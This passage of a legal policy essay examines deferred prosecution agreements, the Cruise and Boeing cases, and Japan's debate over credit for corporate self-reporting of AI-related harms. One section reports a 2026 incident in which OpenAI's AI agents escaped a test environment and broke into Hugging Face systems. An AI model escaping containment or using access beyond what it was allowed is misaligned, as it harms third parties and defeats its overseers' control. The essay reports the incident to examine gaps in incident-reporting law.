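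The department is relying less on monitoring. From 2022 to 2025, between 23 and 52 per cent of each year's agreements and declinations required an independent monitor or regular reports by the company, compared with 59 to 73 per cent from 2019 to 2021. The department ended several monitorships early in 2025. Under the 2026 policy, it will not require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). American practice is therefore becoming a weaker precedent for the monitors that Inatani wanted in serious cases.

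### Cruise and Boeing

Two American agreements applied the approach to products that had hurt people. The first followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

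The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety regulator without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. Cruise gave the regulator the full video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a further report ten days after the crash. These facts come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, which announced a DPA in November 2024.

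Cruise admitted providing a false record to impede the investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with the government, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. Prosecutors gave it credit for a thorough internal investigation, whose findings it published, and for sharing some privileged documents and making witnesses available. The employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning that the government had opened an investigation, so this was not self-reporting.

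The case closely matches METI's idea of answerability, because the charge concerned what Cruise told the regulator rather than how the car drove. It also shows that a company may have much more to lose than the fine. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that Cruise had already agreed to pay the road safety regulator $1.5 million. California had taken away its permit to carry passengers without a driver, and Cruise had stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. A total of $2 million is very little compared with the loss of the business. Whatever discount prosecutors offer, a company in that position might hide a crash to save its permit unless the regulator also considers honesty when deciding about the permit.

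In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million. The department gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure and only partial credit for cooperation, which it said had begun six months late. It did not require an independent monitor.

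On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place and enforce the compliance programme it had promised. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. In 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing instead. The judge dismissed the charge at the department's request in November 2025, though he made clear that he disagreed with the outcome.

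A DPA is supposed to work because the prosecutor can return to court with admissions the company has already made. In Boeing's case, the department had those admissions and concluded that the company had broken its promises, yet Boeing avoided a conviction. The fear of destroying an important company, which made DPAs attractive after Arthur Andersen, also makes it harder to carry out the threat of prosecution. Inatani's plan for administrative fines might avoid some of this difficulty, because an agency can increase a fine without threatening the company's survival.

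METI's section on DPAs mentions neither case. Inatani's 2024 submissions to the Digital Agency came before the Cruise agreement.

### When there is no offence to defer

In both cases, prosecutors had a crime to charge because the company had deceived a regulator. Gibson Dunn finds an allegation of fraud in about 51 per cent of the 709 DPAs, non-prosecution agreements and public declinations since 2000. A DPA suspends a criminal charge, so it needs an underlying offence. If a company has no duty to report a dangerous event, failing to report it is usually not an offence.

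An incident in July 2026 showed how large this gap can be. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious incidents, but the state said this one did not meet the threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

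Kim (2026), in *Who's liable when AI agents go rogue?*, also concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incident. American state laws require reports only for events such as more than 50 casualties, $1 billion in damage, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. European law was broader, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the incident was reportable there, though they warn that future incidents may not be covered. OpenAI did inform the European regulators.

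OpenAI's disclosure is limited evidence that companies will come forward without a threat, because Kim also describes two incidents from May, involving a German wiki site and the coding platform RubyGems, that OpenAI did not make public until outside researchers had found them. Under the American reporting rules as Kim describes them, a prosecutor probably could not have charged OpenAI with failing to report, and so would have had no DPA to offer on that basis.

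Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen SB 53. California's attorney general later subpoenaed the company for more details about the security of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can get information without a DPA, but only after someone outside the company knows enough to ask for it. For Inatani's approach to work for incidents like these, a legislature would first have to require companies to report much smaller events and punish those that conceal them.

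Independent audits could reveal problems earlier. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving outside experts access to confidential information so they can examine leading AI companies, including how the companies use AI internally. They recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. The safe harbours should, in their view, be narrow enough to avoid a gap in liability.

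These safe harbours protect the person who looks for a problem, whereas Inatani would reduce the penalty for the company that has it. The two could work together. An auditor's report could help a prosecutor or agency decide whether a company had searched properly for risks, a judgment that both METI's exemption and Arlen and Kraakman's theory require. The report would also make a company more likely to be caught if it hid something.

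But audits can't yet replace a company's incentive to be honest. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible. At the levels available now, auditors still depend partly on what the company tells them, so a company could pass an audit while withholding the most important warning.

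## The debate in Japan over adopting the idea (to December 2026)

Since June 2018, the agreement system (*kyōgi-gōi seido*) has allowed Japanese prosecutors to make deals with suspects and defendants, including companies, but only in exchange for statements or evidence about someone else's offence. In return, the prosecutor may drop the case against them, file a lighter charge or ask for a lighter sentence. The system covers certain economic, drug and firearms offences. Iwao explains that lawmakers chose areas where prosecutors badly needed evidence and where the public, including victims, would easily understand the bargain. The system does not cover professional negligence causing death, so prosecutors could not use it to get evidence for that charge after a fatal crash.

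### Deals over other people's crimes

Abe and Matsuma (2026), in *日本版司法取引制度の最新動向* ("Latest developments in Japan's plea-bargaining system"), describe six cases. Only in the first, in 2018, did a company make the deal, giving prosecutors evidence from its internal investigation into the bribery of foreign officials over a power station. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the courts convicted three former directors. In the other five, individuals made the deals, including two insiders in the Nissan pay case and an employee of a clothing company. The three most recent cases are smaller: a ¥40 million loan fraud and two cases of local government corruption. In October 2025 the Supreme Public Prosecutors Office announced that it would use the system actively against organised fraud. Prosecutors are therefore using plea bargaining more, but not to reform companies.

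In the power station case, the company investigated itself and escaped prosecution by trading evidence against its directors. This is a little like a DPA, but the law lets a suspect offer only truthful statements, evidence and other help in gathering evidence. It does not include better controls, compensation for victims or an independent monitor.

Suppose a carmaker investigates an AI-related crash and finds that its testing was poor for years, but that no single employee committed a crime. Under the agreement system, it has nothing to offer prosecutors. If it does find a possible culprit, it benefits from making that person look as guilty as possible. Under a DPA, it would earn credit for fixing the tests. *Plea Bargains*, the Embassy of Japan in the UK's notice for a 2019 seminar by two Japanese specialists and a former British prosecutor, made the same general point that the two systems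 look similar but create different incentives. Inatani analysed the agreement system in a 2022 article in *Keihō Zasshi*, which METI cites for its warning against copying only the bargain.

Abe and Matsuma are more hopeful about what companies can gain. They expect Japanese prosecutors and courts to give more weight to a company's cooperation, as their American counterparts do. They also warn that directors who fail to investigate and cooperate may breach their duty of care if the company is then punished. That would give directors who might otherwise stay silent a personal reason to disclose, but only if the company could have got a better result by coming forward.

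### Credit in administrative fines

Japanese agencies already reward companies for reporting their own violations. Since 2005 the Fair Trade Commission has reduced or waived administrative fines for companies that report a competition law violation. According to Iwao, a 2019 amendment removed the limit of five companies that could benefit and allowed reductions for companies that actively cooperate with the investigation.

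Competition law is an easy place to start because a cartel has several members, and each has to worry that another will report first. A carmaker hiding a software fault has no partner who might report it. The nearest substitute is an employee, so the whistleblower rewards in Inatani's plan would have to create much of the pressure to report that cartel members put on each other.

Other agencies are moving in the same direction. In December 2025, a working group of the Financial System Council, which advises the government on financial regulation, proposed larger fines for some securities violations and reduced fines for companies that cooperate after an investigation begins. A month later, the Personal Information Protection Commission announced plans for administrative fines for serious misuse of personal data.

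A change to the law on subcontractors shows how a company's incentive to report itself depends on what happens if it doesn't. Previously, a company that paid its suppliers late could avoid a formal recommendation from the Fair Trade Commission by stopping once the investigation had started, so the credit for reporting added little. Since January 2026 the commission has been able to issue a recommendation even after the violation has ended. Kimeda, writing in the same law-firm newsletter as Abe and Matsuma, notes that companies now benefit from reporting themselves as well as stopping.

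These precedents make Inatani's April 2024 proposal for graded administrative fines without a DPA look fairly realistic. The Diet would still have to create the fines for product safety and choose an agency to impose them.

### Bargaining over one's own guilt

A true DPA would let a company negotiate over its own offence, and the Justice Ministry has been cautious about that. A ministry council that reviewed criminal procedure from July 2022 to July 2025 doubted that the public would accept lighter punishment for people who admit their crimes, and worried about false confessions. But it expected that Japan would eventually have to consider the idea seriously, because more suspects are staying silent or denying the charges. It recommended basic research in the meantime, and a new study group at the ministry took up its report in December 2025.

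The worry about false confessions is much stronger for individuals than for companies. According to the legal guide Chambers' *White-Collar Crime 2025* (2025), Japanese police and prosecutors use arrest and detention partly to interrogate suspects. They cannot detain a company, but it might still admit to a doubtful charge because settling costs less than a trial, and its admission could then hurt an employee who denies wrongdoing.

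Employees face pressure before that point too. Inatani accepted in 2020 that companies' use of their power over staff during an investigation would need legal oversight. Suspects in criminal cases have the right to stay silent and to talk confidentially with a defence lawyer, but an employee who refuses to answer the company's investigators may lose his job. Inatani's plan to protect engineers whose systems met the safety standard would remove some of this danger, but it would not help someone whom the company accuses of hiding test results. A Japanese DPA law would need rules for internal interviews, and probably a rule that a company earns no extra credit for naming more people.

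### Punishment without personal fault

In a 2022 note in the Hiroshima law journal, Iwao contrasts traditional Japanese theory with METI's earlier proposals, which combined strict liability with a DPA. Under the traditional theory, a company can be guilty only if at least one person has broken the law. METI's proposals do not depend on finding a guilty individual in the same way.

Iwao doubts that the opacity of AI justifies giving up on holding individuals accountable. He argues that a large technology company cannot leave all its business decisions to AI, and that a fairly small group of managers still decides important matters such as how to deal with competitors. His example is a 2008 email in which Facebook's chief executive allegedly wrote that "it is better to buy than compete". This is a good reply for decisions of that kind, but it is less convincing for a crash caused by an unforeseen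 interaction between driver and software, which is the sort of case METI had in mind.

METI's later answer is to blame a company for failing to explain and correct a problem, rather than for the accident, which gives the company a fault of its own. But under Inatani's designs of 2020 and 2021, the company would negotiate while facing strict criminal liability, so the objection still partly applies. Offences of lying to investigators or withholding safety data would avoid the objection, because prosecutors would have to prove that the company's staff did something wrong.

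Iwao agrees with METI that the law will need to pay more attention to how companies are organised, but he wants scholars to work through existing theory and settle the scope of punishment before the Diet passes anything new.

### Prosecutors, large companies and victims

Some members of METI's study group saw DPAs as a way to strengthen the position of Japanese prosecutors, who already have wide discretion over whether to charge. METI accepts that Japan would have to discuss how open the negotiations and the final terms should be. It cites American and British prosecutors' published guidelines as a useful model.

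Chambers reports that Japan currently has no rules or guidelines for setting penalties under a DPA or similar agreement. A court might reduce a company's fine for a good compliance system or prompt repairs, but no statute expressly provides for this. The uncertainty is a problem for companies as well as the public, because a company that cannot estimate its discount cannot tell whether reporting is worthwhile. The published charging guidelines that Inatani proposed in 2020 would help both. Requiring court approval, as Britain does, would add a check by someone who did not negotiate the deal.

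Large companies may also get off too lightly. METI wanted to avoid discouraging companies from innovating, but Iwao points out that big technology platforms can hold back innovation, for example by buying potential competitors. Prosecutors may be reluctant to punish an important company even after it breaks its promises, as the Boeing case suggests.

The Digital Agency's group had already warned in 2024 that victims might find DPAs hard to accept. A more practical difficulty is that victims' right to inspect and copy the case records runs from the first day of the trial until the case ends, so they would not have it if prosecutors suspended the case before trial. A bereaved family could receive full compensation and still not learn what the manufacturer knew. Inatani would make companies publish their reform plans in serious cases, but those plans need not describe what happened. A Japanese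 law could deal with this by requiring prosecutors to publish the facts the company admits and to open the file to victims.

### Fines too low to bargain with

Even if Japan settled these objections, its criminal fines are probably too low for a DPA to work. Fines are the only criminal penalty for companies. According to Iwao, the highest maximum in 2022 was ¥1 billion, under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act and the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Close to 700 laws and regulations allow courts to punish companies, but more than 90 per cent of the provisions set the same maximum for a company as for an individual. American federal law allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from an offence, so the possible fine grows with the harm.

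The invented carmaker from Inatani's five-step scale has a 20% chance of discovery and would pay ¥0.5 billion for an investigation. With a maximum penalty of ¥1 billion, hiding the fault costs it ¥0.2 billion on average. Reporting costs at least ¥0.5 billion even if the prosecutor waives the whole penalty, so no discount can make reporting cheaper than hiding. For reporting to be cheaper, the maximum penalty would have to exceed ¥2.5 billion, or the chance of discovery would have to exceed 50%. If the carmaker also owed victims ¥3 billion, the maximum penalty would have to exceed ¥14.5 billion, again assuming a full waiver.

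Besides fines, a company risks having agencies suspend its business or cancel its licence, and the transport ministry can revoke a car's approval if it was obtained by fraud. These measures may cost the company far more than ¥1 billion, but a prosecutor cannot promise to spare it from them unless the agency agrees.

Other parts of Japanese law weaken the threat. Chambers notes that Japan has no failure-to-prevent offences, so prosecutors must first prove that a particular officer or employee committed a crime. When two companies merge, the surviving company does not take on the criminal liability of the one that disappears. Japan also has no American-style class actions, which probably reduces what a company would have to pay in civil cases for hiding a fault that did slight harm to many people.

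The Diet would therefore need to raise penalties and introduce credit for reporting at the same time. Higher fines alone would have the perverse effect Arlen describes, and credit would give companies too little reason to report if fines stayed as they are.

### AI law without penalties

Japan's AI Act, passed in May 2025, gives the government much less to bargain with. Saito, Namba and Sano (2026), in *日本のAI法制* ("Japan's AI legislation"), explain that only one of its 28 articles really addresses companies. Under that article, companies should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government measures. The Act has no penalties.

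The Act does require the government to study cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and to give companies guidance or advice. According to press reports that Saito and colleagues mention, officials may also name the companies in some cases. The risk of being named could discourage companies from disclosing incidents, because the Act itself promises no benefit for reporting and imposes no fine for staying silent. The government could apply Inatani's idea on a small scale by promising to consider early reporting when it decides whether to name a company, and this might not need a new statute.

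The Act may become stricter. When it passed, committees in both houses of the Diet asked the government to consider binding rules if existing laws could not handle new risks. They also asked it not to demand excessive disclosure from companies. In its second basic plan for AI, in July 2026, the government promised to keep reviewing the Act and to work further on who should be responsible when AI causes harm.

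### METI's guide to civil liability

In April 2026, METI published a guide on how existing civil law applies when AI harms a third party. Shirane and Yasuda (2026), who summarise the guide for a law firm, stress that it creates no new rules. Liability therefore still usually depends on negligence, although a METI report of September 2025 had argued for strict liability.

The guide separates AI that helps a person decide from AI that replaces the person's decision. If a person is supposed to check the output, the user must take as much care as they would without AI, and the developer mainly has to explain the system's limits and serious risks. If the AI replaces human judgment, the user must instead set up a sound process and keep monitoring how it performs. The developer must also meet a higher standard, because users will rely on the output.

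In one example, a company inspects bags with an AI X-ray system that very occasionally misses a foreign object. The system misses the tip of a knife blade, and a customer is hurt. The company does not have to recheck every image. A court would look at whether the company sent uncertain images to experienced staff, checked whether the model was getting worse, and used past errors to improve it.

This gives companies some reason to monitor their systems, since good monitoring is part of the defence. It resembles the duty-based liability that Arlen and Kraakman considered, in which a company that does its duty pays nothing. But a company that finds it was careless gains nothing by saying so, and its monitoring records may help the victim's case. As the guide notes, victims will struggle to prove negligence or a defect when the company holds the evidence. It usefully discusses how existing law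 might help them, but courts will decide how far.

### The November 2026 panel

The government is considering new rules on responsibility for AI. On 22 October 2026 a council of ministers and experts on AI and digital reform met for the first time. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議* ("AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council"), reports that Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara, who chairs the council, called for a review of the AI Act and related laws. He left the details of stronger AI governance until after the new year.

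A panel under this council began work on 24 November. Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the panel of 12 experts, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The panel is discussing legal liability and relief for people harmed by AI, and aims to report as early as June 2027. Its immediate concern is AI agents that shop or book travel for people. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel, current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible.

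The news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), in *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* ("Who is responsible when AI orders over budget?"), describes two main themes: responsibility for contracts that AI agents make, and how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed professionals. Neither theme is about criminal penalties or DPAs. The panel planned to meet again on 3 December and to settle its basic approach to regulation by the end of the year.

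Inatani's problem could still come up, because who should pay for an unwanted purchase may depend on why the agent made it, and the provider will often hold the logs. For a wrongly booked hotel, a simple duty to hand over the logs would probably be enough. That duty would be less reliable if an agent had caused serious damage, because the provider would have more to lose by disclosing them.
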